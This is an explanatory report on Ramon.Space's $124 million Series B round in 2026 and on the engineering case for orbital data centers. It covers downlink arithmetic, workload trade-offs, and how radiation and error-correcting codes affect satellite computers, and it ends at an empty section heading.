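# Ramon.Space's $124 million funding round and computing infrastructure for data centers in orbit

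## The funding round and the company behind it

Ramon.Space is an Israeli company that designs computers for satellites. These computers process and store data aboard the spacecraft and route it onward. The company is named after Ilan Ramon, Israel's first astronaut, who died in the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. On November 17, 2026, it announced that it had raised $124 million, about twice its previous total. So far its business has been supplying computers that serve the satellites they fly on, but it also plans a prototype data center in orbit. Several newspapers linked the funding to orbital data centers.

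### The terms of the round

The Israeli business newspaper Globes reported who invested in *Israeli space computing co Ramon Space raises $124m* (2026). PSG, an American investment firm, led the round. The lead investor normally negotiates the price and conditions that the others accept. Micron Technology, which makes memory chips, invested for the first time, as did Senvest, an investment manager, and Phoenix Financial, an Israeli insurance and investment group. Existing shareholders StageOne, Deep Insight and Grove Ventures, all venture capital funds, also invested.

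Ramon.Space plans to spend the money on production capacity, faster development of new products and growth abroad. Avi Blizovsky (2026) specifies the United States and Europe in *רמון ספייס הישראלית גייסה 124 מיליון דולר למחשבים שפועלים בחלל*, an article for the Israeli science site Hayadan. The company has about 130 employees, nearly double the roughly 70 reported in 2023 by the Davidson Institute, the educational arm of Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science. Its chief executive, Avi Shabtai, told Globes that the company will double its current workforce.

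The announcement called this a Series B, an early-to-middle round of private investment that usually pays for the expansion of a business that already has a product. The company sells new shares at a negotiated price. A Series B comes after a small "seed" round and a Series A, but the term has no legal definition, and companies and investors use these labels loosely.

PSG is a growth equity firm, which means it buys into companies that already have customers and want capital to expand. Venture capital funds invest earlier, often before anyone knows whether the product will sell, and buyout funds invest later and take control. In a press release, PSG (2025) said that it takes majority and minority stakes in growth-stage companies, manages more than $28 billion and has an office in Tel Aviv. Its chairman, Peter Wilde, summed up the strategy in the release as "small software at scale". Ramon.Space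 is an odd fit because, although it writes a good deal of software, it sells hardware and wants the new money partly for production. Still, PSG likely saw existing sales it wanted to enlarge, though this is a tentative inference from the firm's usual practice and not from any accounts.

Micron has a different motive. Globes called it a strategic investor, meaning one that invests partly because the recipient matters to its own business. Micron is developing a memory chip for use in space, according to *Ramon.Space's $124M Series B Is a Bet on Satellite Compute* (2026), an investment blog analysis by Nexithon Technologies. A supplier of satellite computers is an obvious buyer for such a chip. Micron's investment is therefore decent evidence that a large chip maker expects a market for memory in orbit, but weaker evidence about the value of Ramon.Space's shares, because Micron could profit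 from selling chips even if the shares did poorly.

What a buyer of shares would most want to know is missing from the coverage. Neither The Jerusalem Post, in *Ramon Space tech firm raises $124 million to power orbital data center*, which quoted the company's statement at length, nor Shubham Chaturvedi (2026), in *Ramon.Space Raises $124 Million in Series B Led by PSG*, gave a valuation, a revenue figure or an order book, the total of signed orders not yet delivered. The valuation matters because it fixes how much of the company the investors got:

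share sold = money invested ÷ value of the company after the investment

Ramon.Space's valuation can't be worked out from the size of the $124 million round alone, because it also depends on the share of the company that investors received. A 20 percent stake would imply a valuation of $620 million, while a 40 percent stake would imply $310 million.

Shabtai has said that contracts in the space industry can reach tens of millions of dollars, Nexithon Technologies reported. One contract of that size would be large for a company of 130 people, but his remark was about the industry in general and does not show how many contracts Ramon.Space has signed.

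### Satellites, downlinks and data centers

Most new satellites fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the ground. At a height of 500 km, a satellite circles the planet in about 95 minutes and stays above any one ground station's horizon for at most about 12 minutes at a time.

During that window the satellite transmits its data to the ground over the downlink. The amount it can send is the speed of the radio multiplied by the time in view, so a radio that sends 1 gigabit per second for 10 minutes delivers 75 gigabytes. Any remaining data has to wait for another station or another pass, and when the satellite's storage fills up, the operator has to delete some of it or stop recording. Blizovsky gave these two limits, narrow bandwidth and short contact windows, as the reason for putting a powerful computer on a satellite. Both limits are mainly a matter of cost, since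 an operator can rent more ground stations, buy a faster radio or relay data through other satellites.

Ramon.Space sells an alternative called onboard processing, which means computing done on a satellite for that satellite's own mission. Blizovsky's example is an imaging satellite that compares each new picture with an older one of the same place and transmits only the pictures in which something has changed. If one picture in fifty showed a change, the same 75 gigabytes would hold fifty times as many useful pictures. On a communications satellite, the processor handles traffic between users, and the operator can change how it does so by loading new software after launch. The company lists "5G non-terrestrial networks" among its markets, the industry's name for mobile phone service that reaches the handset from a satellite.

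An orbital data center is one or more satellites whose main job is to compute and store data for other users. Its chips may be much the same as those used for onboard processing. Even a small satellite counts if it sorts pictures for a dozen others, but an imaging satellite that sorts only its own does not, however powerful its processor. The data can come from other satellites or from Earth. In March 2026, *Ramon.Space, Ingrasys Aim To Fly Prototype Orbital Data Center In 2027*, an article in the trade publication Payload, reported that Ramon.Space intends to process data for satellites already in orbit, unlike competitors who want to move computing up from the ground. Its partner in the project, Ingrasys, is a server maker that belongs to the Taiwanese electronics group Foxconn.

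### From Ramon Chips to Ramon.Space

Dov Alon and Ran Ginosar founded the company in January 2004, according to Startupim's *Ramon.Space*, a profile in a database of Israeli technology companies. Ginosar is a professor at the Technion, the technical university in Haifa. The founders called the company Ramon Chips, and for its first sixteen years its business was radiation-hardened chips, which are designed from the start to keep working at a stated, high level of radiation.

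Startupim's collection of old press coverage includes a 2011 report in the electronics magazine EE Times that the Israeli manufacturer Tower was making a radiation-hardened processor for Ramon. It also records that Ramon Chips licensed a signal-processing design from the company CEVA in 2015 for its RC64 processor. Payload's *Ramon.Space Raises $26M* (2023) dates the company's first payloads in space to 2014. In August 2020 the newspaper Haaretz ran a story headlined "The Israeli company that has come as close as possible to the sun". The Davidson Institute connects the company with Solar Orbiter, a probe that studies the Sun at close range, and with Juice, the European Space Agency's mission to Jupiter's icy moons.

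In 2020, according to Globes, Ramon.Space shifted its focus to computing infrastructure for space. It now sells complete computers, with storage, networking and software, rather than processors that satellite builders must design a computer around. Grove Ventures made a seed investment in November 2020, according to Startupim. Six months later, Ramon.Space (2021) announced its Series A, describing its products as "supercomputing" for space and saying that its technology had flown on more than 50 missions without a failure.

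Ramon.Space has planned an orbital data center since at least 2022, when its slides named "Data Center in Space" as the goal. In June 2023 Shabtai told Payload that the company's customers were in three segments, communication, Earth observation and data centers. This counts in the company's favor, because it did not adopt the idea in 2026 just to follow a trend among investors. But four years after the slides, the data center was still a prototype that had not flown.

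Several writers have called Ramon.Space a startup, among them SpaceWatch.GLOBAL (2021) and Grove Ventures, in *Ramon.Space Raised $26M to Take On-Orbit Computing to The Next Level*. The word fits the company's ownership, since venture funds have financed it only since 2020 and it is growing on their money, but it makes the company look riskier as a maker of satellite computers than its history supports. By November 2026 Ramon.Space was 22 years old and its products had been in space for twelve years. This matters because buyers in the space industry ask for flight heritage, a record of earlier use in space that a supplier offers as evidence of reliability. The company has shown that its processors and its computers aboard single satellites work. It has yet to demonstrate a working data center or show that it can manufacture at the scale for which it has now raised money.

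Writers disagree about which country the company is based in. Ramon.Space datelined its 2021 release from both Palo Alto, California, and Yokneam, in northern Israel. SpaceWatch.GLOBAL reported the same news two days later and placed the company in Palo Alto. In June 2023, Via Satellite described it as based in Israel in *Ramon.Space Raises $26M from Foxconn Subsidiary, Other Investors*, while Misha Lu called it a "US-based startup" in *Ramon.Space attracts funding from Foxconn subsidiary and UMC Capital*, and the Davidson Institute wrote that its headquarters were in California. Payload called it "Israeli-headquartered" in March 2026, and Chaturvedi called it "US-headquartered" in November 2026.

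The most likely explanation is that the company has kept an American address for customers and investors while its engineers work mostly in Israel. Globes, which interviewed Shabtai, wrote that the company's primary operations are in Israel, with a presence in the United States and Britain and a new center planned in Germany. Chaturvedi reported that in May 2026 the company also announced a facility near Denver for product development and customer programs. Where the company is based has some commercial importance. Shabtai told Globes that he expects large government spending from countries that want "sovereignty" in AI and in space, meaning capacity that no foreign power controls, and those governments will want to know whose export rules their supplier has to obey.

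### Adding up the money

Ramon.Space has raised about $180 million since its founding, according to three reports on the November round, by Blizovsky, Chaturvedi and Nexithon Technologies. The three figures are probably not independent, since Chaturvedi wrote of "reported total funding" and Nexithon Technologies credited the number to Ramon.Space and Payload.

StageOne led the $17.5 million Series A in May 2021. In June 2023, Ingrasys and the Strategic Development Fund, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi, supplied most of a further $26 million. With the new $124 million, the rounds with published amounts add up to $167.5 million, about $12.5 million less than the company's total funding.

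| Date | Amount | Label | Investors named |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Not published | Seed | Grove Ventures |
| May 2021 | $17.5 million | Series A | StageOne (lead), Deep Insight, WorldQuant Ventures, UMC Capital, Grove Ventures |
| June 2023 | $26 million | "Strategic financing round" (Payload); "Series B" (Grove Ventures) | Ingrasys, Strategic Development Fund, Grove Ventures, Deep Insight, UMC Capital |
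| February 2025 | Not published | SAFE | Essentia Venture Capital |
| November 2026 | $124 million | Series B | PSG (lead), Micron, Senvest, Phoenix Financial, StageOne, Deep Insight, Grove Ventures |
| **Published amounts** | **$167.5 million** | | |

Startupim's profile, last updated before the November round, lists $43.5 million across five rounds. That equals the sum of the 2021 and 2023 rounds, so the database must list the other three without amounts. Those three include the seed investment and a February 2025 SAFE from Essentia Venture Capital. A SAFE, or "simple agreement for future equity", is a contract under which an investor pays immediately and receives shares later, usually at the next round that sets a share price.

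In June 2023, Payload reported that the company had raised more than $45 million, when its announced rounds totaled $43.5 million. At least $1.5 million of the gap therefore predates the SAFE, and Grove's seed money is the likely source. At most about $11 million of the gap arose after June 2023, and the SAFE may account for some or all of it. But a SAFE normally converts into shares at the next priced round, and companies sometimes count the converted amount as part of that round. If Ramon.Space included Essentia's money in the $124 million, that money cannot also explain the gap.

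The rounded total of "about $180 million" could mean anything from $175 million to $185 million, which puts the gap between $7.5 million and $17.5 million. The published figures can't explain the gap, but there is little reason to find it suspicious, since small early investments often go unannounced. On either total, roughly 70 percent of all the money the company has raised arrived in November 2026.

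Two Ramon.Space funding rounds have been called a Series B. Grove Ventures, which invested in both, used the name for the $26 million round in 2023, and the company used it for the 2026 round. The company's own June 2023 release, which Space Insider reprinted as *Ramon.Space Raises $26M to Fuel the New Era of Space Computing Infrastructure*, opens with just "$26M in funding". A database search for "the Ramon.Space Series B" may therefore lead to the wrong round. The repeated label is also a poor guide to the company's stage. The 2026 round is at least the fifth or sixth time the company has taken outside money.

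Ingrasys, the Strategic Development Fund, UMC Capital and WorldQuant Ventures all invested in earlier rounds, but none of the November reports lists them among the investors in the new one. Globes wrote that the existing investors "including" StageOne, Deep Insight and Grove took part, so others may have joined without being named. Ingrasys's absence would be the most notable because it manufactures the company's products and is its partner in the data center project, though it remains a partner whether or not it bought more shares.

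### Server farms in the headlines

Globes published the story in Hebrew and English on the same afternoon, both under Meytal Vaizberg's byline. The Hebrew version, *בונה תשתית לחוות שרתים בחלל* (2026), appeared at three o'clock with a headline that translates as "Building infrastructure for server farms in space: the Israeli company that raised $124 million", but its subheading describes a company that develops computing infrastructure for satellites. The English version appeared half an hour later with a headline that refers to a "space computing" company and doesn't mention server farms.

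The English article describes data centers in orbit as "one of the areas the company is targeting". Vaizberg wrote that Ramon.Space wants to supply their computing equipment, much as other firms do for data centers on the ground. The Hebrew headline is literally defensible, since the company does want to build infrastructure for such sites, but it overstates their role in the funding round. A reader who sees only the headline will think the round is meant to fund a server farm, when its stated purposes are production, new products and foreign markets for a business that mostly serves ordinary satellites.

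The Jerusalem Post went further, writing in its headline that the company raised the money "to power orbital data center", which suggests that one already exists. The company's statement in the same article lists things that will depend on computing in space, starting with AI applications and autonomous missions and ending with the "future orbital data center". The newspaper also wrote, in its own voice, that Ramon.Space "currently leads the space computing infrastructure market". The claim may be true, but the article gives no market share, ranking or other evidence that would let a reader check it. The company has used similar language about itself for years, calling itself "a world leader" in its 2021 release and "a leader" in one from March 2026.

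Other headlines focused more on the product. Blizovsky's described the round as funding for "computers that operate in space". Joshua Faleti's (2026) one-line summary in *Ramon.Space Raises $124 Million Series B to Expand Orbital Computing Infrastructure* included both increased production of onboard computers and progress on plans for orbital data centers. Nexithon Technologies took the opposite view from the Hebrew Globes, titling its analysis a bet on satellite computing, "Not Orbital Data Centers". That title better reflects what the company's customers use today, but it oversimplifies. Shabtai has talked to reporters about data centers since 2023, and investors who bought shares in November 2026 also bought a stake in that project. Neither The Jerusalem Post nor Chaturvedi reported how much of the $124 million will go to it.

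Ramon.Space gave the most careful description of its data center project before the funding round, when it announced the project with Ingrasys in March 2026. It said that such facilities would "complement terrestrial data centers and cloud infrastructure" and would handle data generated in space that is hard to process efficiently on Earth. The announcement describes a computer in orbit whose customers are other satellites, whereas "server farm" makes most people think of a warehouse on the ground that runs websites and AI models for the public.

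## Choosing which computing to do in orbit

A computer is harder to run in orbit than on the ground because the operator has to pay to launch it, has to keep it powered and cool there, and normally can't repair it. So the operator first has to decide which work benefits enough from running in orbit to justify the added cost and difficulty. That depends mostly on where the data come from and how soon someone needs the result.

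### Three kinds of space computing

In onboard processing, a satellite works on its own data. Via Satellite (2026) reported that on March 25, 2026, the Pelican-4 satellite, operated by the Earth-imaging company Planet, photographed the airport at Alice Springs, Australia, and found the airplanes in the picture with an AI model running on an onboard Nvidia module. The satellite didn't have to send the raw picture anywhere first. But one satellite can power and cool only a modest computer, which sits idle whenever the satellite has no work for it.

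An orbital data center for data from space is a computer shared by several satellites, which send it their raw data. It then sends the results to the ground. *Deep Tech to Space* (Weiss, Sagmeister and colleagues, 2026), a study by IBM and others for the European Space Agency (ESA), compared this arrangement with onboard processing. A shared computer can handle heavier work but needs much more capacity on the links between satellites. This approach is at an early stage. The radar-satellite operator Synspective aims to demonstrate processing its data on partner satellites, according to Aviation Week's *Synspective Plans SAR Data Crunching On Orbital Compute Satellites*.

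Orbital data centers that process data from Earth do work such as training AI models or answering questions with them. In October 2026, Google received the first AI response from one of its data center chips in orbit (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). The response was a haiku by Google's Gemma 4 model (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku*). On December 1, Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin AI computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). The argument for doing this work in orbit rests on sunlight in space and on shortages of power, cooling and land on Earth, not on anything about the data themselves.

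Ramon.Space's planned data center is meant to handle data from space. The company told Payload that satellites are producing data faster than "ground infrastructure can realistically handle". This claim is narrower than the ones Google's and SpaceX's ambitions depend on, and it can be tested with simple arithmetic.

### A downlink example

A hypothetical imaging satellite circles the Earth every 95 minutes and records for a fifth of each orbit. Its sensor produces 5 gigabits per second (Gb/s), its radio sends 1.2 Gb/s, and it passes over one ground station for 8 minutes per orbit.

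data recorded = 5 Gb/s × 1,140 seconds = 5,700 Gb

data sent = 1.2 Gb/s × 480 seconds = 576 Gb

About nine tenths of the data stay on board. The operator has to discard, compress or store them, and storage only postpones the problem because each orbit adds another 5,700 Gb. That would come to about 11 terabytes a day.

Published figures for real satellites and images suggest the example is reasonable for a very sharp camera. Weiss and colleagues put typical download speeds at tens to hundreds of megabits per second (Mb/s), with passes of a few minutes, although the best Earth observation satellites reach several Gb/s. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues, 2026) uses commercial satellite pictures of harbors and coasts in which each pixel covers 30 to 70 cm. The average scene was 1.3 gigabytes of raw data.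 The satellite in the example could record about 550 such scenes per orbit and send down about 55.

A coarser sensor may not have this problem. Weiss and colleagues describe a wildfire scout with 100-meter pixels that produces only about 5 Mb/s. If it recorded for the whole orbit, it would collect about 29 Gb, which a 100 Mb/s radio could send in a single 8-minute pass. Ramon.Space's claim about ground infrastructure therefore holds for only some satellites. This depends mostly on image resolution, since halving the width of a pixel quadruples the data.

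### Ground stations, relays and compression

An operator could instead rent more ground stations. At 1.2 Gb/s the example satellite needs 79 minutes to send everything, so a station would have to be in view for five sixths of every orbit, much of it over ocean. Weiss and colleagues warn that even several hours of contact a day can be prohibitively expensive. But an operator that can already send half its data needs only one more pass per orbit. More stations are the better choice when the shortfall is small, customers want complete pictures and an hour's delay does no harm.

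Lasers carry far more data than radio, but clouds block a direct laser link to the ground, and few ground stations can receive one. In a laser relay, the imaging satellite sends its data to a second satellite that can reach a suitable station. At 100 Gb/s, the rate Weiss and colleagues assumed for links between satellites, the example's 5,700 Gb would take 57 seconds to send. This works only if the relay network has spare capacity to the ground. Where it does, a relay is a serious rival to Ramon.Space's planned data center. Both options require the client satellite to have a fast link to another satellite, but the relay delivers all the data instead of a selection.

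Compression is usually the first thing to try, because it needs little computing and keeps the whole scene. Lossless methods typically shrink a picture only two or three times, well short of the tenfold reduction in the example. Stronger methods discard detail. ESA's small satellite Φsat-2 carries an AI compressor, and ESA's *AI for image compression* reports that the compressor's developers mapped buildings just as well from decompressed pictures as from the originals. That result may not hold for a fishing boat a few pixels long. Compression also uses capacity to send empty sea, as Goudemant and colleagues point out, since it reduces the bits in each pixel whatever the pixel shows. It is a better choice than computing in orbit when users want the whole scene and can accept some loss of detail.

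Falling prices strengthen all these alternatives. In a short commentary, *The orbital computing business is sending less data home (Tech Economics)*, technology adviser Neely (2026) writes that sending all data to Earth could stay cheaper than processing it in orbit.

Sending data to the ground for processing is usually too slow when the satellite itself has to react. *Flight of Dynamic Targeting on the CogniSAT-6 Spacecraft* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite that looks ahead along its path, checks the view for clouds or heat, and then decides where to aim its camera. The satellite passes over a point 500 km ahead in little more than a minute, so it has to decide on board unless it has a continuous link to the ground.

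### Five workloads

The table applies the same considerations to five kinds of work.

| Workload | Data to move | Urgency | Computing needed | Best place today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire detection | Small to moderate | Minutes | Small | Onboard |
| Ship tracking | Large | Minutes to hours | Small | Onboard |
| Routing satellite phone calls | Small per call, but continuous | Fractions of a second | Moderate, continuous | Onboard where no ground station is in view |
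| AI training | Very large, mostly between chips | Low | Enormous | Earth |
| Chatbot queries | Tiny | Seconds | Large | Earth |

**Wildfire detection** belongs on the satellite because it is urgent. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the German company OroraTech runs it on nine satellites. The computer is an Nvidia module in a 10-watt mode, and the smallest detection model takes up about half a megabyte. The company aims to send an alert within 10 minutes of a satellite passing over a fire. The satellite may be an hour from its next ground station, but an alert is small enough to send over a slow link through another satellite. OroraTech's satellites pass over fire-prone regions about twice a day, so a new fire may burn for hours before the 10 minutes begin, a delay that more satellites would shorten but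 faster computers would not.

**Ship tracking** has a stronger case for computing in orbit based on data volume, since most pictures of the sea show only water. Goudemant and colleagues ran their ship detector on a circuit board that drew about 30 watts and took 5.6 seconds to process an average scene. Recording one ship's position and type takes 9 bytes, so the records for the 349 ships in an average scene take up about 3 kilobytes, compared with 1.3 gigabytes for the picture.

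Companies often cite finding fires and ships as reasons to compute in space, but a small computer on the imaging satellite can already do both without a data center. Ramon.Space sells such computers, so its existing products compete with its planned data center. The data center is better suited to jobs that are too demanding or too infrequent to justify a computer on every satellite, or that combine data from several satellites. Processing radar data, as Synspective intends to do, may be one such job.

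**Routing phone calls** is different because the data start and end on Earth. A simple satellite repeats the phone's signal to a ground station, where ordinary network equipment directs the call. A satellite with a capable processor can decode the signal and choose the route itself. This saves little time near a ground station, because a radio signal travels 500 km in under two milliseconds. Over an ocean, where no station is in view, the satellite has to pass the call to other satellites, so some routing must happen in orbit. Shabtai told Globes that he expects the cellular industry to merge with the space sector, but routing calls does not require an orbital data center.

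**AI training** is the least suited to orbit. It splits one calculation among thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, which takes millionths of a second per message on Earth. Weiss and colleagues simulated 200 satellites and found that a message between two satellites took 63 thousandths of a second on average. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that training should stay on the ground for now. Flying satellites close together would shorten the delay, and Google plans to test a laser link between two satellites, according to Neely. But neither of the usual reasons for computing in orbit applies to training, because nobody needs a training run to finish within minutes and its data come from Earth.

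**Chatbot queries** are easier, because a question and its answer take up only a few kilobytes and a single satellite can answer if the model fits on its chips. Google's haiku shows that this works, but not that it has a benefit. A data center on the ground can answer the same question without sending it to space, so the case for running chatbots in orbit depends on computing being cheaper there. The satellite also has to keep working until the answer is complete. Li and colleagues found that heat could interrupt an AI model in orbit partway through a task, so the software had to save its progress and resume.

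### What operators have measured

Demonstrations of computing in orbit are more common than measurements of what it saves. Li and colleagues report one of the clearest measurements, from the Chinese satellite BUPT-2. Their software sends only the parts of a program that have changed, and the satellite assembles the new version on board. This cut the time to transmit an update by 56.54 percent on average and by 91.18 percent at best, and every update arrived correctly. The saving is on data sent up to the satellite, so it doesn't show that onboard processing reduces the load on the downlink. It still matters for onboard processing, because an operator who can't easily update a model has to keep using the one the satellite launched with.

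Cloud filtering has the longest record of any in-orbit processing of data bound for Earth. ESA's Φsat-1 used an AI model to recognize cloudy pictures so that it didn't have to send them. *Adaptive and Robust Image Processing on CubeSats* (2025) reports that such filtering has reduced the number of images sent to Earth by up to about 67 percent. In the downlink example, a cut of that size would leave about 1,900 Gb, still more than three times what one pass can carry.

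Sending only the parts of a picture that show ships saves more data, though Goudemant and colleagues estimated the savings using stored pictures and tests on the ground. They divided each scene into square tiles and sent only those in which the detector found a ship. These tiles contained 98 percent of the ships and made up 29 percent of the data. Sending only a small crop around each detected ship reduced the data to 3 percent but kept only 83 percent of the ships. In the downlink example, the tiles would take three passes to send, while the crops would fit easily into one. The scenes were mostly busy harbors and coasts, so savings on the open sea should be larger.

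Most claims about how quickly onboard processing can deliver answers are targets. Planet said its aircraft test could help reduce the time to an answer "from hours to minutes". Italy's IRIDE satellite program aims to give first information about burnt areas within minutes to hours, according to Thind, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing*. The paper compares IRIDE with a European wildfire service that takes days, but that service works in periodic cycles, so a faster schedule on the ground could close part of the gap. Onboard processing can also be slow, taking up to 45 minutes on Φsat-2, almost half an orbit, according to Albani, Melega and Longepe (2026), in *The ESA Φsat-2 mission*.

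### How the choice goes wrong

The most serious mistake is to discard data that someone later needs. If the detector misses a ship and the satellite sends only crops, nobody on the ground can recover the ship's image. A false alarm only wastes some of the downlink, so Goudemant and colleagues set their detector to report even doubtful ships. But a satellite that keeps only images of ships will still lack data for questions nobody has asked yet, such as an investigation into an oil slick a month later.

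Φsat-2's operators had planned to send down only the results of the AI applications, but during testing after launch they decided to give users fuller image data as well, according to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025). The mission is partly meant to help people develop AI applications, so its users may want the fuller data more than a coast guard would. A precaution that requires less transmission is to keep the originals on the satellite for a few days and send them on request, though at 11 terabytes a day that takes a lot of storage.

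A second danger is a model that nobody can check. Goudemant and colleagues had to simplify their detector's arithmetic to run it on the chip. At the same confidence setting, the share of ships it found fell from 83.8 to 76.1 percent. They noticed the drop because an expert had already marked the ships in their images. An operator who receives only the detections can't make that comparison, so a failing detector is hard to tell from a sea with few ships. Φsat-2's team downloads raw data along with the results, measures how well each application performed and adjusts those that fall short.

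*TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026) offers a compromise in which the satellite sends down only the pictures its model classifies with low confidence, and a stronger model on the ground classifies them again. In a test on 5,400 stored satellite images, this reduced the data sent down by 85.77 percent and raised accuracy from 90.08 to 95.20 percent. The method can't catch mistakes the onboard model makes with high confidence. To find those, the operator would have to download a random sample of the pictures the satellite would otherwise discard. Sampling even one in a hundred would reveal a detector that had stopped working.

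With an orbital data center, the link between satellites can become the new bottleneck. If the client in the downlink example had only a 1.2 Gb/s radio for reaching the data center, it would again need 79 minutes to send one orbit's data. The client would need a laser terminal or a much faster radio, and an operator can't practically add either after launch. Older satellites with slow links would therefore be poor customers.

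Laser links have interruptions too. Weiss and colleagues assumed that a link shuts down whenever it points within 30 degrees of the Sun, so data must take another route or wait in memory. Ramon.Space's March 2026 announcement gave no speed for the links between its data center and client satellites, so an outsider can't tell which satellites the data center could serve.

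## Protecting processors and memory from radiation

An orbital data center is useful only if its computers return correct answers. Radiation in orbit changes stored bits, freezes processors and occasionally destroys them. An operator can buy chips that resist radiation, or buy ordinary chips and deal with errors as they occur. Ramon.Space built its business on radiation-hardened chips, while Google is flying the AI chips it uses in its data centers on Earth.

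### Where the radiation comes from

The radiation around Earth has three main sources. Earth's magnetic field traps protons and electrons in the Van Allen belts, two rings around the planet. The Sun releases bursts of particles, mostly protons, during solar storms. Cosmic rays arrive from outside the solar system. They are sparse, but a few are nuclei of heavy elements such as iron, which deposit far more energy in a chip than a proton does.

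A satellite's radiation exposure depends on its orbit. At 500 km, a satellite flies below the most intense parts of the radiation belts except over the South Atlantic, where Earth's magnetic field is weak and the inner belt dips closer to the ground. Satellites in low orbits receive much of their dose there, a few minutes at a time. Those that cross the polar regions, where the magnetic field gives less protection, also receive more solar particles and cosmic rays than those that stay near the equator. The dose rises steeply above about 1,000 km, and geostationary satellites, at 36,000 km, must withstand the outer belt for 15 years or more.

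*Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a study of whether such satellites could be profitable, therefore considers several orbits instead of using a single figure for low Earth orbit. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Google's Suncatcher project, estimates that a chip behind 10 mm of aluminum would absorb about 150 rad a year in a near-polar orbit in almost constant sunlight. One rad is 0.01 joules of absorbed energy per kilogram of material, and a krad is 1,000 rad.

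### What radiation does to a chip

Total ionizing dose damages chips gradually. Passing particles knock electrons loose in a transistor's insulating layers, leaving positive charge behind. As the charge builds up, the transistor leaks current or switches late, and eventually the chip stops working. Radiation also knocks atoms out of place in the silicon, which tends to hurt solar cells and light sensors more than processors.

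Single-event effects come from one particle and can happen on the first day in orbit. The mildest is a flipped bit, in which a stored 0 becomes a 1 or the reverse. This doesn't damage the hardware, but Move the Needle's *Indiana University and imec to test chips for space radiation* (2026) explains that the device may keep using the altered information until something corrects or overwrites it. In an AI model, a flipped bit might change nothing or might spoil every answer until the operator reloads the model.

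Latch-up is more dangerous. The arrangement of transistors in ordinary chips creates an unintended path between the power supply and ground, which is normally off. A particle can switch that path on, and it stays on until the power is turned off. The resulting short circuit can burn out the chip.

A functional interrupt happens when a particle upsets the circuits that control a chip, causing a processor to freeze or a drive to stop responding. The chip usually recovers after a restart, but sometimes the operator has to turn the power off and on again.

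### Designing for a particular orbit

An engineer begins with a dose budget. Software models supply the number of trapped particles and solar protons along the orbit, and another program works out how much energy gets through the shielding. For Google's orbit and a five-year mission, the sum is short:

150 rad per year × 5 years = 750 rad

Engineers normally want parts that survive a multiple of this figure, because the models are uncertain and chips vary. They also need an error budget, which is the number of wrong answers and the amount of lost time the customer will accept. Occasional errors are acceptable in software that detects ships in images, but not in a computer that fires thrusters.

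Designers choose parts to fit the budgets. Some radiation-hardened chips can be built on an ordinary production line. ESA's *Microprocessors* describes one, the LEON2-FT, whose circuit design protects it against flipped bits. NASA's new space processor comes in radiation-hardened and radiation-tolerant versions for different missions, according to Wind River's *Why HPSC Is a Big Deal for Space Exploration* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* (2026) reported that its maker rates it at 100 krad.

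*The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out radiation-hardened chips for affordable AI computing in orbit, arguing that they are expensive, slower and several manufacturing generations behind. But it also lists hardened parts aboard SpaceX's Starlink satellites, including one made on a fairly modern 7-nanometer process. The objection therefore applies to the AI accelerators, not to every chip around them.

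Aluminum shielding stops electrons and slow protons well, but fast protons and cosmic rays pass through it. A sheet 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square meter, so a box 30 cm on each side would need almost 15 kg of aluminum. Doubling the thickness would double that mass but would not halve the number of flipped bits, because the particles that still get through are the most penetrating ones. Engineers therefore use shielding mainly to control the total dose and rely on electronics and software for most of the remaining protection.

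### Correcting errors

An error-correcting code stores extra bits from which a memory controller can work out which bit has changed. Suppose the data are the four bits 1011. The controller adds three check bits, each chosen so that its group contains an even number of ones:

- Check A covers bits 1, 2 and 4, which are 1, 0 and 1, so A is 0.
- Check B covers bits 1, 3 and 4, which are 1, 1 and 1, so B is 1.
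- Check C covers bits 2, 3 and 4, which are 0, 1 and 1, so C is 0.

If a particle flips bit 3, the data become 1001. When the controller repeats the checks, A passes but B and C fail. Bit 3 is the only bit that both B and C cover but A doesn't, so the controller flips it back.

This code can't correct two flips. If bits 3 and 4 both change, only check A fails, so the controller treats the check bit itself as the error and passes on 1000 as if it were correct. One more check bit, covering the whole group, lets the controller detect a double error but not correct it. Server memory commonly uses the same method with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, which increases the memory needed by an eighth.

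Single flips turn into double ones if they aren't corrected, so the controller also scrubs the memory, meaning it reads through all of it at intervals and rewrites anything it has corrected. Scrubbing twice as often halves the rate at which independent flips pair up. It doesn't help when one particle flips several neighboring cells at once, which is more likely in the stacked memory of data center AI chips, according to *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026). According to the same paper, the commercial memory in small satellites typically has no error correction.

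Codes protect stored data but not calculations. For those, designers can run three copies of a circuit or program and take a majority vote. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong during a task, and the copies fail independently, then:

chance that exactly two fail = 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 ≈ 0.000002997

chance that all three fail = 0.001³ = 0.000000001

The combined chance of error is about 3 in a million, about 330 times lower than with a single copy. A wrong value passes the vote only if two copies contain the same error, so the real figure is usually lower for values longer than one bit.

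The calculation assumes that the three copies fail independently. If a fault in a shared power supply upset all three once in 100,000 tasks, that alone would cause three times as many failures as independent errors in two copies do. Voting also takes about three times the hardware and power, which is much easier to accommodate in a small control circuit than in a large AI chip.

Particle physicists have tested triple voting in harsher conditions than low Earth orbit. In *Single event effects in the HCCStar ASICs for ITk strip upgrade*, Peng, Dandoy and colleagues (2026) put chips for a particle detector in a proton beam. They estimate that in service the voting circuits will correct about ten flips per bit per year, and that one of the chip's data paths will lose about one part in ten billion of its data.

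### Cutting power, restarting and testing

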